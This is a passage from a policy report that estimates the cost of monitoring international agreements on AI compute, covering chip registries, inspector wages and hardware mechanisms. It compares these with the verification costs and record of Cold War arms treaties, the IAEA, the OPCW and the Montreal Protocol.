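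Koopmanschap and Barten expect chip tracking to keep working fairly well as the threshold falls. Stealing a few chips in transit is easier than stealing thousands, but there is no particular size at which tracking stops working. If tracking failed badly, governments could halt production at the few factories that make the chips. Secret factories can't yet make frontier AI chips, and if smaller factories became useful to violators, they would still be easier to find than the small data centres they supplied.

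**Finding hidden capacity.** This task becomes impractical if monitors must look for small enough data centres, because there are so many of them. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 study by Pilz and Heim, which estimated that the world had 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW (enough to power about 10,000 H100-equivalents) and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW (about 100 H100-equivalents). The first range was a 70% confidence interval and probably an undercount, and more data centres have been built since. Both ranges include many data centres that do little or no AI work.

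Inspectors could visit 20,000 data centres if they had a list, but to find an undeclared one they have to distinguish it from every other building that looks like it. The cooling towers that reveal a large site are on only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres, but the air-conditioning units that would cool 100 H100-equivalents are on 43% of American commercial buildings. Millions of American businesses are large enough to draw 100 kilowatts. So a larger budget probably won't do much to help satellites find sites below 10 MW.

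Suppose a country had a million buildings that could hold such a site, and a quick look inside each cost $5,000. Searching them all would cost $5 billion, which some governments could afford. But no government would open that many buildings to foreign inspectors, and the search would be out of date before it ended.

The proposed superintelligence treaty relies on national authorities for monitoring. The proposal suggests that intelligence services can probably find sites of around 10,000 H100-equivalents, while governments find smaller ones on their own territory through reporting laws, sales records and interviews with technicians. This could work well against a company that breaks its own country's law, but it does little against a government that is hiding the site itself. Koopmanschap and Barten don't analyse how rival countries would check each other's domestic enforcement.

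Ownership records provide a rough upper limit on how many chips could be hidden. Epoch AI left 4.5 million chips untraced. It attributed about 1.1 million of them to China without naming the owners, and the rest belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the 4.5 million, leaving about a million unaccounted for. A single violator with a million chips as powerful as H100s could perform 10²⁷ operations in about a month. The unaccounted-for chips are presumably spread among many owners with nothing to hide, although the records don't prove this.

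### How low do proposals set the threshold?

Koopmanschap and Barten compare the thresholds in four 2025 proposals: the superintelligence treaty, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human* by Aguirre. Besides banning large training runs, three of them would monitor or license smaller runs and the sites that could perform them. The table counts one H100 for every 10¹⁵ operations per second, roughly the chip's peak speed.

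| Proposal | Training runs banned above | Training runs monitored or licensed above | Sites monitored or licensed above |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* | 10²⁵ FLOP | None given | None given |
| *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²² FLOP | 16 H100s |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10¹⁷ FLOP/s (100 H100s) |
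| *Keep the Future Human* | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10¹⁸ FLOP/s (1,000 H100s) |

All three site thresholds are well below the 10,000 H100-equivalents at which satellite detection becomes reliable. *A Narrow Path* would also ban sites above 10¹⁹ FLOP/s (about 10,000 H100s), and *Keep the Future Human* would ban those above 10²⁰ FLOP/s (about 100,000 H100s). Outsiders could probably detect most violations of those bans, but they would have much more trouble finding an unlicensed site of 100 or 1,000 H100s.

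The 16-chip rule is the most demanding. At the rate assumed above, 16 H100s would take about 18 days to reach the treaty's monitoring threshold of 10²² FLOP and five years to reach its ban at 10²⁴. A single cluster of that size therefore poses little danger, but many of them together could be dangerous. To get this margin of safety, members have to track equipment that any company with half a million dollars could buy.

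### An illustrative wage bill

Suppose each site has five inspectors who cost $300,000 a year each. Five people are about the minimum for keeping one on duty at all hours, since a week has 168 hours. Inspecting each site then costs $1.5 million a year. Inspecting 1,000 sites, which is within the range for data centres above 10 MW, would cost $1.5 billion a year. Inspecting 20,000 sites, the middle of the range for those above 0.1 MW, would cost $30 billion a year and require 100,000 inspectors.

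*The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026) puts the cost of a one-gigawatt AI data centre at $35–60 billion to build and about $1 billion a year to run. The smaller annual wage bill is at most 4% of that construction cost, and the larger is at least half of it. At $31,000 each, the world's 20.2 million frontier chips would be worth about $630 billion. The smaller annual wage bill is 0.2% of that value, and the larger is nearly 5%.

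The cost per chip depends heavily on the size of the site. The next table assumes that construction costs per megawatt are the same at every size, which is only roughly true.

| H100-equivalents at the site | Power | Construction cost | Inspectors' wages per chip per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | $3.5–6 billion | $15 |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | $350–600 million | $150 |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | $35–60 million | $1,500 |
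| 100 | 0.1 MW | $3.5–6 million | $15,000 |

Inspectors cost almost nothing compared with the chips at the largest sites, but at the smallest, two years of their wages would cost about as much as the chips. An agreement could therefore save a lot by requiring owners to move their chips into fewer buildings. If all 20.2 million chips were as powerful as H100s and sat in sites of 100,000, five inspectors per site would cost about $300 million a year, compared with $3 billion for sites of 10,000.

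The wage of $300,000 is a compromise between two very different labour markets. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari) reports that inspectors at the international nuclear and chemical weapons agencies earn $80,000–130,000 a year, while senior engineers working on frontier AI may earn $500,000–3 million. The bill for 1,000 sites would be $500 million if every inspector earned $100,000, and $5 billion if every inspector earned $1 million. Most inspectors wouldn't need to be AI engineers, because technicians can check serial numbers and seals. Four technicians on $100,000 and one engineer on $1.1 million would cost $1.5 million per site, the same as five inspectors on $300,000. Hiring enough engineers would still be difficult, especially as they could leave for better-paid jobs at the companies they had inspected.

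Monitoring would cost less if inspectors visited sites instead of living at them. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities, or just over two per facility. If a team of five visited each site for a week twice a year and worked 40 weeks, it could cover 20 sites. This would cut the cost of monitoring 20,000 sites from $30 billion to $1.5 billion. Andersson Sundén and colleagues recommend a similar arrangement, in which most monitoring is continuous and remote, and inspectors respond to anomalies. However, members would have to trust the monitoring equipment between visits, and the visits would have to be thorough. A 2026 American indictment alleges that chip smugglers showed inspectors replica servers. Avellar and Grunewald therefore advise inspectors to test whether the equipment they are shown works.

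Delays could cost owners more than the inspectors do. The Carnegie Endowment's *The Compute Coalition* estimates that opening a year late would cost a 100 MW American data centre more than $500 million over its lifetime. If the loss is proportional to the delay, a site that waits a week for its verification equipment loses nearly $10 million, enough to pay five inspectors for more than six years. Equipment that slows the chips is also expensive, because losing 1% of a one-gigawatt data centre's output wastes $350–600 million of its construction cost.

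### More states and more certainty

Each state that joins an agreement adds chips and sites to monitor, and can also multiply the number of inspection programmes. If ten states each sent their own inspectors to the other nine, there would be 90 programmes, while a shared inspectorate would need only ten. In the arms control treaties that Andersson Sundén and colleagues examined, bilateral agreements relied on the parties' own inspectors 95% of the time, while multilateral ones used an institution's inspectors about half the time. A shared inspectorate is cheaper to run, but all ten states have to agree on its equipment and staff.

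High certainty about declared sites can cost little because inspectors can check a sample of records. If a share p of an operator's records is false and inspectors check n at random, the chance that they find at least one false record is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. In an example from Cankaya and colleagues, 3,200 checks have a 96% chance of catching an operator that falsifies 0.1% of its records. About 1,400 more checks would raise that to 99%. If the operator falsified only 0.01% of its records, inspectors would need ten times as many checks for the same chance of catching it. Looking for smaller violations therefore adds much more to the cost than demanding more certainty about a violation of a given size.

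Cankaya and colleagues point out that the number of checks doesn't depend on the number of records. This is true if the violation is a fixed share of the total, but not under a ban on training runs above a certain size. A state with a million H100-equivalents performs about 1.3 × 10²⁸ operations a year. A forbidden run of 10²⁵ operations would be 0.08% of that, and if the records were of equal size, inspectors would need about 4,000 checks for a 96% chance of finding it. If the state doubled its chips, the same run would be half as large a share, and inspectors would need twice as many checks.

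Members can also buy certainty by combining methods. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes six that are largely independent:

- security features built into the chips
- network taps that record the data passing between chips
- sensors that measure power use and similar signals
- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence

If three independent methods each missed half of all violations, together they would miss one in eight. Each additional method costs about as much as the last but reduces the risk by less, so returns diminish, as assumed in the earlier cost model.

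### Which methods are ready?

Members of an agreement signed today would have to rely on the methods that cost the most to run. Ansari rates 20 hardware-related mechanisms by how close they are to use. "Near-term" mechanisms need engineering work but no new research. The table gives some of these ratings and adds what probably drives each mechanism's running cost.

| Method | Ansari's rating | Main driver of running cost |
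|---|---|---|
| On-site inspections | Usable now | Number of sites |
| Cloud providers' records of who uses which chips | Usable now | Number of providers |
| Power monitoring | Usable now for rough checks | Number of sites |
| Chip registry | Near-term | Number of chips and owners |
| Location checks by timing signals | Near-term for software | Number of servers |
| Meters built into chips | Needs research | Very little once installed |
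| Cryptographic proof of what a model was trained on | Needs research | Share of the training that inspectors re-run |
| Approval of each training run by several governments | Speculative | Number of large runs |

According to Ansari, the mechanisms that a treaty between rivals needs most are also the least mature. Whistleblower programmes and interviews are an exception, since governments could introduce them quickly and cheaply. But *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes their effectiveness as unclear, because it depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are.

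Meters built into chips would largely replace a running cost with a fixed one. In one design that Ansari reviews, thousands of tiny security circuits take up less than 1% of an H100. Each counts down an allowance of calculations and stops the chip when the allowance runs out. Building them into every chip would add little to its price. Developing them would take leading chip companies an estimated 18 months to four years, and getting enough of the new chips into use would take another four years. If work began in 2026, the system would be ready between 2032 and 2034.

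Harack and colleagues think devices outside the chips could be designed, built and deployed much sooner, perhaps after several months of concentrated work. Such devices don't need the most advanced manufacturing, so rival states could produce them together or inspect them more easily. Owners could also add them to chips they already have. But Harack and colleagues acknowledge many open questions about the cost and difficulty of using network devices at scale. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives a slightly more cautious estimate of up to two years to develop and test one design, which attaches a secure processor to each AI chip.

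In the meantime, governments would have to use inspections and intelligence. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary* of that work says inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras almost immediately. Early monitoring would therefore be labour-intensive, and its cost per site should fall if the hardware works.

### What will make monitoring more expensive?

Better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given capability, so an agreement has to cover smaller training runs over time. Suppose, for simplicity, that the compute needed halves every year. An agreement that needs to cover sites above 10 MW today would need to cover those above 0.1 MW in less than seven years. On the 2023 estimates, that would increase the number of sites from about 1,000 to about 20,000. The wage bill for permanent inspectors would grow by 57% a year, doubling roughly every 18 months.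 In Gan's main example, doubling the cost of monitoring was enough to prevent an agreement.

This calculation includes only data centres that inspectors know about. Over the same seven years, a violator's hidden site could shrink from a size that satellites can probably find to one that fits in a shipping container. Chips missing from the registry at the start would also become more dangerous, since their owner could do more with them each year.

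The agreement might eventually have to cover new kinds of hardware. MIRI considers most ordinary processors and graphics cards too weak to need monitoring for now, but expects that states will have to widen the definition of AI compute as algorithms improve. Harack and colleagues already regard the best consumer graphics cards as nearly as capable as specialised AI chips. Monitoring these cards would involve a very large number of private owners, so it would be much cheaper to exclude them, but that would leave some AI work outside the agreement.

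Distributed training, in which developers train one model across several sites, creates a similar problem. A rule that exempts small sites relies on each site working alone. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each could jointly carry out a large run, so inspectors may have to monitor all of them. Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) across continents over ordinary internet connections. Although these models are small by frontier standards, the technique weakens one of the cheaper proposals, which is to limit how fast groups of chips can exchange data. Under such a limit, the chips could still answer users' questions but would be inefficient for large training runs. The limit would hinder developers less if they needed less communication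 between sites.

### What could make it cheaper?

The chip industry is concentrated, which keeps tracking costs down. In 2023, fewer than two dozen facilities worldwide made chips at the more advanced levels of manufacturing. Ansari argues that this advantage may not last, and that governments can use it for about as long as it takes to develop and spread the best monitoring hardware. Koopmanschap and Barten are more confident that the supply chain will stay concentrated in the coming years. If Ansari is right, members who wait for cheaper monitoring hardware may have many more factories to watch.

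Automation could reduce the wage bill. Avellar and Grunewald expect language models to do much of the comparison of export licences, shipping documents and inventories. IFP describes a more ambitious idea in which an AI system that both sides trust examines secret records, reports only whether the operator has complied and then has its memory wiped. Neither side yet has a system it could trust this much. AI also makes some existing checks more expensive, because inspectors working by video must now guard against convincing fakes.

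Most of these savings apply to chips that inspectors already know about. Cheaper sensors and faster document checks won't help much in finding a small undeclared site. Starting the registry early would help most. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if monitors track every new chip, they only need to search for chips that were already in circulation when the agreement began. Governments could start recording sales before they agree on any limits, which would leave fewer chips to search for later.

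## What did earlier treaties spend on verification, who paid, and what did it catch?

Earlier arms control treaties cost very little to verify compared with the weapons they limited. In the mid-1990s, the United States spent about $1 billion a year, less than 0.4% of its military budget, on carrying out all its arms control agreements. Inspections tended to cost less than officials forecast. The record of detecting violations is weaker. For more than ten years, international inspectors visited Iraq's declared nuclear sites without discovering its secret weapons programme, and the Soviet Union ran a huge biological weapons programme while bound by a treaty that had no inspectors.

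### What the United States expected to pay

In 1990, the United States was about to enter five new agreements with the Soviet Union, one of which also included both sides' European allies. The Congressional Budget Office's *U.S. Costs of Verification and Compliance Under Pending Arms Treaties* (1990) estimated their cost to the American government. The table gives its ranges in millions of 1990 dollars.

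| Agreement | One-time cost | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| START, on long-range nuclear weapons | 410–1,830 | 100–390 |
| Conventional Forces in Europe (CFE), on tanks, artillery and aircraft | 105–780 | 25–100 |
| Two treaties limiting underground nuclear explosions | 85–200 | 50–100 |
| US–Soviet Chemical Weapons Agreement | 45–220 | 15–70 |
| Total | 645–3,030 | 190–660 |

Consumer prices have risen about 2.5-fold since then, so the yearly total would be roughly $0.5–1.7 billion today. The one-time costs include destroying American weapons as well as inspecting Soviet ones.

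START accounts for more than half of the total, partly because it was expected to include permanent monitoring of missile factories. Inspectors would live beside the factory, fence it off and check everything large enough to contain a missile. Permanent monitoring is much more expensive than short inspections. Under the INF Treaty of 1987, which banned American and Soviet ground-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, a three-week shift of 30 American monitors at a Soviet factory cost $645,000–780,000. A short-notice inspection of a Warsaw Pact base cost $22,000–115,000.

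CBO left satellites out of these totals because their budgets were secret. It thought one KH-11 imaging satellite probably cost $1.25–1.75 billion including launch, about as much as two years of all the inspections in the table at the top of their cost range. But the United States already had such satellites for other purposes, and CBO doubted that the country would buy many more to verify the treaties.

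### What it actually paid

*The Costs, Risks, and Benefits of Arms Control* (Krass 1996) compared forecasts like these with the first few years of experience. The next table shows some of the results, in millions of dollars at the prices of the time.

| American cost | Forecast | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| INF short-notice inspections, 1991–2001 | 10–20 | 7.5 |
| INF factory monitoring, per year | 30–50 | 12.4 |
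| All INF monitoring over 13 years | 641–1,216 | 490 |
| CFE, per year | 35–178 | 36–60 |

The average INF inspection cost $60,000, or about $150,000 in today's money. Verifying the CFE Treaty cost close to the low end of the forecast because the treaty limited the number of inspections, none were on American soil, and NATO allies shared inspection teams. Inspectors also didn't have to watch tanks being destroyed, because they recorded the serial numbers beforehand and came back afterwards to look at the pieces.

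Negotiators also removed some of the most expensive provisions. Under START, they had planned to permanently monitor four or five missile factories in each country, but settled on one. By 1992, a Senate committee expected START to cost $100–200 million a year. The 1990 estimate works out to $127–512 million a year if the one-time costs are spread over the treaty's 15 years.

The savings are partly an accounting effect. The Defense Department counted its military inspectors as free because it would have paid them anyway. The totals also omit the cost of counterintelligence work and of the officials who analysed the results, though Krass thought such items would add only a few per cent. Satellites and other intelligence would add much more. If a tenth of the budgets of the three main intelligence agencies went to arms control, it would come to about $1 billion a year, roughly as much as everything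 else combined.

Being inspected can cost more than inspecting. The United States reportedly spent about $100 million protecting communications near Magna, Utah, where Soviet inspectors monitored a missile factory. The same amount would have paid for the American share of factory monitoring in both countries for eight years.

Destroying weapons, unlike inspecting them, cost far more than expected. The estimate for eliminating American chemical weapons rose from $1.7 billion in 1985 to more than $10 billion in 1994, mainly because of technical problems and environmental and safety rules. Congress had ordered the destruction before either chemical weapons treaty existed.

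Krass's clearest example of wasted money is a method for measuring nuclear tests. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty limited explosions to 150 kilotons. American officials insisted on lowering a cable into a hole near the bomb and timing how fast the explosion crushed it. Supporters claimed this measured the yield to within 30%, compared with 50% for distant seismographs. The Congressional Budget Office expected monitoring to cost $50–100 million a year. Krass saw no military benefit in the extra precision. A Soviet planner who wanted to exceed the limit couldn't know how large the test would look on American seismographs, so imprecise monitoring was already a deterrent. Both countries then stopped testing, and the United States kept its inspectors on standby for about $4 million a year.

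### What international inspectors cost

The IAEA's safeguards check that states don't divert nuclear material to weapons. In the mid-1990s, the agency spent about $70 million a year on safeguards at 858 facilities and other locations, or roughly $180,000 per location in today's money. In the early 2020s, it spent roughly €150 million a year on them from its regular budget. It covered more than 1,400 locations in 2025, according to El Balad's *الوكالة الذرية تكشف الحساب النووي للعالم*, an Egyptian news report on the agency's annual statement. At the early-2020s level of spending, that is about $125,000 per location, almost a third less in real terms than in the mid-1990s. The agency carries out nearly 3,000 field visits and other checks a year, so each costs around $60,000, including laboratories and headquarters staff.

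Greater efficiency may explain some of the fall, but Krass found signs of strain after a decade of flat budgets. Between 1990 and 1994, inspection days fell by 14%, and the share of facilities where the agency fully met its own goals fell from 83% to 68%.

The IAEA also has to spend most of its money where it expects to find nothing. As a neutral body, it can't inspect a state more closely just because others distrust it, so it concentrates on the states with the most nuclear material. In the mid-1990s, at least 85% of the safeguards budget went on countries that posed virtually no threat, and Germany and Japan alone accounted for 60%. An AI inspectorate would probably waste less in this way. If it allocated inspections by computing capacity, most would go to the United States and China, the two countries that most want to check each other.

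The agency's conclusions depend on how much a state lets it see. For 2025, it concluded that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use in 75 of the 138 states that grant it wider access. In the other 63, it could conclude this only for the material they had declared. The UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026) reports that the agency drew no conclusion about Iranian material it couldn't verify, including 440 kg of highly enriched uranium. A bigger budget wouldn't have overcome the lack of access in Iran. Field inspections there stopped in February 2026 because of the war, and by June inspectors had returned only to the Bushehr power plant, according to the IAEA (2026).

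The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which verifies the Chemical Weapons Convention, has also cost less than forecast. Krass reported that it was expected to need $150–250 million a year, or about $300–500 million in today's money. Its budget in the 2020s has been roughly €70–90 million a year. Before the pandemic, it carried out 241 inspections of industrial sites a year, and by July 2023 it had verified the destruction of all the stockpiles that members had declared, about 72,000 tonnes. Syria joined in 2013 and declared a stockpile, but OPCW investigators later concluded that its air force had used sarin in 2017.

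### What would it cost to have no limits?

The cost of verification matters less if a treaty's limits save money on weapons. In 1990, CBO estimated that START and the CFE Treaty would together save the United States at least $9 billion a year. It estimated that compliance and inspections for all five agreements would cost at most $0.7 billion a year after initial spending. CBO acknowledged that improving relations with the Soviet Union might have produced many of the same savings without any treaty.

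CBO returned to the question in 2020, when New START was the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces. The treaty restricted each country to 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 missiles and bombers. Breaking Defense's *New START’s Demise Could Cost DoD $439B, Or Nothing* reports CBO's estimates of what the Defense Department would have to spend if the treaty ended and the United States expanded its forces. The figures are in billions of 2020 dollars, in addition to spending already planned.

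| Warheads and how they are added | One-time cost | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1,700–2,200 | 0 | 0 |
| 3,000–3,500, mostly on existing types and numbers of missiles | 0.1 | None given |
| 3,000–3,500, with more missiles, submarines and bombers | Up to 172 | 3–8 |
| 6,000, with more warheads per missile | 88–149 | 4–10 |
| 6,000, with more missiles, submarines and bombers | 410–439 | 24–28 |

These costs depend on a decision to expand, and CBO didn't predict whether a president would make one. If the United States kept to its existing plans, the end of the treaty would cost it nothing. The figures also exclude the cost of producing new warheads, which the Energy Department pays for.

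We can estimate roughly how much monitoring would have to reduce the chance of a US expansion to pay for itself. CBO's highest 1990 estimate for START was $390 million a year, or about $780 million in 2020 dollars. With one-time costs spread over 30 years, expanding to 6,000 warheads would cost between about $7 billion and $43 billion a year, depending on the route. Monitoring would therefore pay for itself if it reduced the chance of the cheapest expansion by 11 percentage points, or of the most expensive by about two. If the United States had no intention of expanding, monitoring would save it nothing on weapons and would need some other justification.

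Monitoring can prevent a military buildup even when cheating would achieve little. In 2012, the Defense Department judged that Russia could gain no militarily significant advantage by cheating on New START, according to the Arms Control Association's *CBO Report Strengthens Case for New START Extension*. The association, which campaigns for arms control, argued that extending the treaty would reduce planners' need to assume the worst about Russian forces and spend more on American ones.

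That benefit shrank before the treaty ended. In 2022, Russia declared 1,549 deployed warheads, one below the limit. According to GAO's *Nuclear Arms Control* (2023), a report by the American government's auditors, Russia stopped meeting some of its obligations that year and suspended its participation in February 2023, citing American support for Ukraine. The United States then withheld some of its own data and inspections. The treaty expired in February 2026, having already used the only extension its terms allowed.

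### Free-riding on the inspectors

Monitoring meant to stop free-riding is itself a public good. Every member can use an inspectorate's published findings whether or not it paid, so members can leave others to fund the inspectorate.

Suppose ten states each gain $150 million a year from an inspectorate that costs $600 million. Together they gain $1.5 billion, so the inspectorate is worth funding. But a state that expects the other nine to pay saves $60 million by withholding its share, and the inspectorate keeps 90% of its budget. If all ten reason like this, there is no inspectorate, since none of them gains enough to fund it alone.

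The usual solution is to assess each member's contribution in advance, broadly according to its ability to pay. The United States has traditionally paid about 25% of the IAEA's budget. But assessment doesn't guarantee payment. The Korea Times' *Funding crisis leaves UN nuclear watchdog begging for resources* (2026) reports that the United States and China, which together owe 45% of the budget, have increasingly failed to pay on time. In June 2026, the agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, warned that it would be unable to meet its legal obligations unless significant payments arrived soon. The newspaper's figure of roughly $250 million probably refers to the two countries' share, which would put the whole budget at about $560 million.

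The penalty for not paying is weak. A member can lose its vote once it is more than two years in arrears. The United States and China could therefore each withhold two years of dues, a combined 90% of the agency's annual budget, before either risked its vote. The agency can hardly threaten to stop inspecting, because the members that had paid would suffer too. In NATO, by contrast, Olson and Zeckhauser found that the largest member paid more than its share.

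The IAEA partly makes up for flat budgets with voluntary contributions. The IAEA's *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification Resource Mobilization Priorities* explains that the regular budget pays for inspections, while better equipment and methods increasingly depend on gifts from member states and other partners. These gifts keep the agency running, but donors can choose what to fund, and a state that fears inspection is unlikely to pay for better instruments.

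A second solution is for one state to pay for all the monitoring because it gains so much from it. American spy satellites worked this way during the Cold War. The United States wanted them for military reasons, and arms controllers treated the information as a "free good", a phrase Krass quotes. Its allies benefited without paying. But the owner of a satellite can decide what to share and when, so other countries have to trust its account.

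The Open Skies Treaty of 1992 was meant to reduce this dependence. Members could fly over one another's territory with cameras, and any member could buy the images from any flight. Operating the aircraft cost an estimated $100,000 to $150,000 per flight. The images added little to what American satellites already showed, but they gave smaller countries their own evidence. The flights could also provide evidence of a violation that intelligence agencies had first found by secret means they did not want to reveal.

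The inspecting and inspected states can also split the cost. Under most of the treaties CBO studied, the inspecting state paid its own staff and their travel to the other country, and the host paid for escorts, meals, lodging and transport within its borders. Each side therefore had some reason not to ask for too much. The Soviet Union also saved money by often flying its inspectors on the commercial airline Aeroflot and by inspecting missiles by eye, where the Americans installed an X-ray machine that cost about $40 million.

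In *Governing the Commons* (1990), the political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied communities that had managed pastures, forests and irrigation systems for generations, often without outside enforcement. She found that the successful ones typically had monitors who were users themselves or answered to the users. The rules often kept the money and effort needed for monitoring low. Where farmers took turns using an irrigation canal, the next farmer in line was already waiting and would notice if the current one took too long. In the Swiss village of Törbel, the official who fined people for putting too many cows on the common pasture kept half of the fines. Monitors also learned how many others were complying, which helped them decide whether to keep complying themselves.

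Ostrom's work suggests giving somebody a private reason to watch, so that monitoring doesn't depend entirely on contributions to a common fund. Two rival states that inspect each other are like the farmers at the canal. Each wants the information for its own protection and will pay for it even if nobody else does. This incentive weakens in a large group, where most members would rather rely on the two main rivals' inspections. The successful communities she studied were also mostly small, and people could see what their neighbours were doing, but rival states can't see what the other is doing with its chips.

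### Three treaties and their violations

Three treaties with very different monitoring arrangements show how violations have come to light. The table gives the main violation of each.

| | INF Treaty | Biological Weapons Convention | Montreal Protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Intensive inspections until 2001, plus satellites and other intelligence | No inspections | Atmospheric stations run for scientific research |
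| Violation | A Russian cruise missile, tested from the late 2000s | A Soviet weapons programme with tens of thousands of staff | About 13,000 extra tonnes of CFC-11 emissions a year after 2012 |
| When others exposed it | 2014 | Suspected in 1980, largely revealed by a defector in 1989 | 2018 |
| Time from start to exposure | About six years | About 14 years after the treaty took effect | About six years |
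| What followed | The United States withdrew in 2019 | Russia admitted the programme in 1992 | Emissions fell to about their earlier level by 2019 |

Under the **INF Treaty**, the United States destroyed 846 missiles and the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846. Inspectors first checked all the declared bases, 133 of them Soviet, within 60 days. Each country could then make up to 20 short-notice inspections a year, a limit that fell in stages to ten, for a total of 185 over 13 years. American inspectors also monitored a factory at Votkinsk, where the Soviet Union made a permitted missile that closely resembled a banned one.

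No violation on the scale seen later came to light while these inspections lasted, but this is weak evidence that they deterred cheating. Krass argues that neither side had a military reason to cheat in the late 1980s, and that the inspections mattered mainly because agreeing to them showed the Soviet Union wanted to cooperate.

Inspections ended in 2001. According to American intelligence, Russia began testing a banned cruise missile, the 9M729, in the late 2000s, and the United States publicly accused it of a violation in July 2014. Russia denied it. Continuing inspections after 2001 might not have exposed the missile sooner, because the treaty gave inspectors no right to visit suspicious sites that a party hadn't declared. American intelligence found the violation, but the United States couldn't persuade Russia to give up the missile. CBO lists several suspected Soviet violations that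 American monitoring detected in the 1970s and 1980s, including a large radar at Krasnoyarsk, and concludes that the difficulty in most cases was likewise getting the Soviet Union to change its behaviour.

The **Biological Weapons Convention**, which took effect in 1975, banned an entire class of weapons but had no inspectors. The Soviet Union was already building up a new programme, partly inside a civilian organisation called Biopreparat, and kept expanding it after the ban. In April 1979, anthrax killed at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States suspected a leak from a military laboratory and raised the matter in 1980, but it had no right to investigate.

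Meselson and colleagues settled the question in *The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak of 1979* (1994), after Russia allowed them to visit. They mapped where the victims had been and found that most lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory. The scientist Vladimir Pasechnik had already described much of the programme after defecting to Britain in 1989, and President Yeltsin had admitted its existence in 1992.

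Inspectors might have made the programme riskier to run, but they would have struggled to find all of it. Krass notes that even breweries and yogurt plants could produce biological weapons, so inspectors would have to cover a vast number of ordinary businesses and would still reassure few people. During the 1990s the parties discussed adding verification, but the United States rejected the resulting draft in 2001.

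The Montreal Protocol phased out CFC-11, a gas used to make insulating foam, because it destroys ozone. Production was supposed to stop everywhere by 2010. Governments report their own production, and according to these reports it had been close to zero since 2006.

Montzka and colleagues showed in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (2018) that the reports were incomplete. CFC-11 stays in the air for about 50 years, so its concentration was still falling, but the decline had slowed by about half after 2012. They estimated that emissions had risen by 13,000 tonnes a year, give or take about 5,000, or 25%. Old foam and refrigerators also leak CFC-11, but the pattern of the readings suggested new production.

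A year later, *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (Rigby et al., 2019) used stations in South Korea and Japan that happened to be downwind to trace much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions there were about 7,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, mainly around Shandong and Hebei provinces. This explained at least 40–60% of the global rise. The study couldn't rule out other sources because many parts of the world had no station close enough.

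The stations cost the protocol almost nothing, since research agencies already ran them to study the atmosphere. Their findings were hard to dismiss as one government's intelligence. China tightened its enforcement, and global emissions fell by about 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019. Because the factories were breaking the law, the Chinese government could act against them without giving up a national programme. The outcome might have been different if it had been hiding its own production, as the Soviet government did with its biological weapons.

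### Can AI agreements expect similar results?

A six-year delay in detection was tolerable for CFC-11, because a few years of extra emissions would set back the ozone layer's recovery only slightly. It would be far too long for a secret training run, since in Gan's main example the other country has at most 12 months to respond. Low-cost monitoring that works well for a slow, reversible harm may therefore be useless for an AI breakout, though it could be enough for an agreement to share research costs.

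AI also produces no signal as easy to detect as a gas that spreads around the world. In one respect it is more like biology: the same data centre can serve customers or train a forbidden model, much as a yogurt plant can make food or weapons. But unlike microbes, which can multiply in a tank, advanced AI chips come from a few factories and have serial numbers, so counting them is more like counting missiles under the INF Treaty.

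Even that comparison understates how hard an AI agreement would be to verify. The INF Treaty banned all missiles of certain kinds, so seeing a single one was enough to prove a violation. Most proposed AI agreements would permit smaller training runs, so inspectors would have to distinguish allowed work from forbidden work on the same machines. Krass similarly argues that missiles are easier to monitor under a complete ban than under a limit on numbers.

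Governments also tend to sign treaties they can verify, and negotiators leave out whatever they can't. This is a selection effect like the one Downs and colleagues describe for compliance. The CFE Treaty had no permanent factory monitoring, partly because European governments feared losing industrial secrets. START dealt with nuclear cruise missiles at sea through a separate political declaration, and nobody could reliably verify their numbers. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty was signed in 1974, but the United States didn't ratify it until 1990 because of doubts about verification.

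New START counted missiles and bombers, which satellites can see. It left out stored warheads and shorter-range nuclear weapons, and Russia may have up to 2,000 of the shorter-range weapons. GAO reports that American officials want a future treaty to cover all nuclear weapons. The more intrusive equipment that could help verify one, such as devices that measure a weapon's radiation, may need another five to ten years of development.

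The low costs of past verification therefore come mostly from agreements on large, countable objects. They are a reasonable guide to the cost of registering chips or inspecting large data centres, but a poor guide to the cost of checking what the chips compute. The Biological Weapons Convention is the main exception to the selection effect, because governments signed it knowing that they couldn't verify it. If governments signed an AI agreement that they couldn't verify, a violation could stay hidden for just as long.

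## What does monitoring cost besides money?

Monitoring reveals some of an inspected state's secrets and exposes honest members to false accusations. Either problem can stop an agreement that every member could afford. The United States spent a reported $100 million protecting its communications near a Soviet inspection post in Utah to limit the loss of secrets.

### Enough transparency, but not too much

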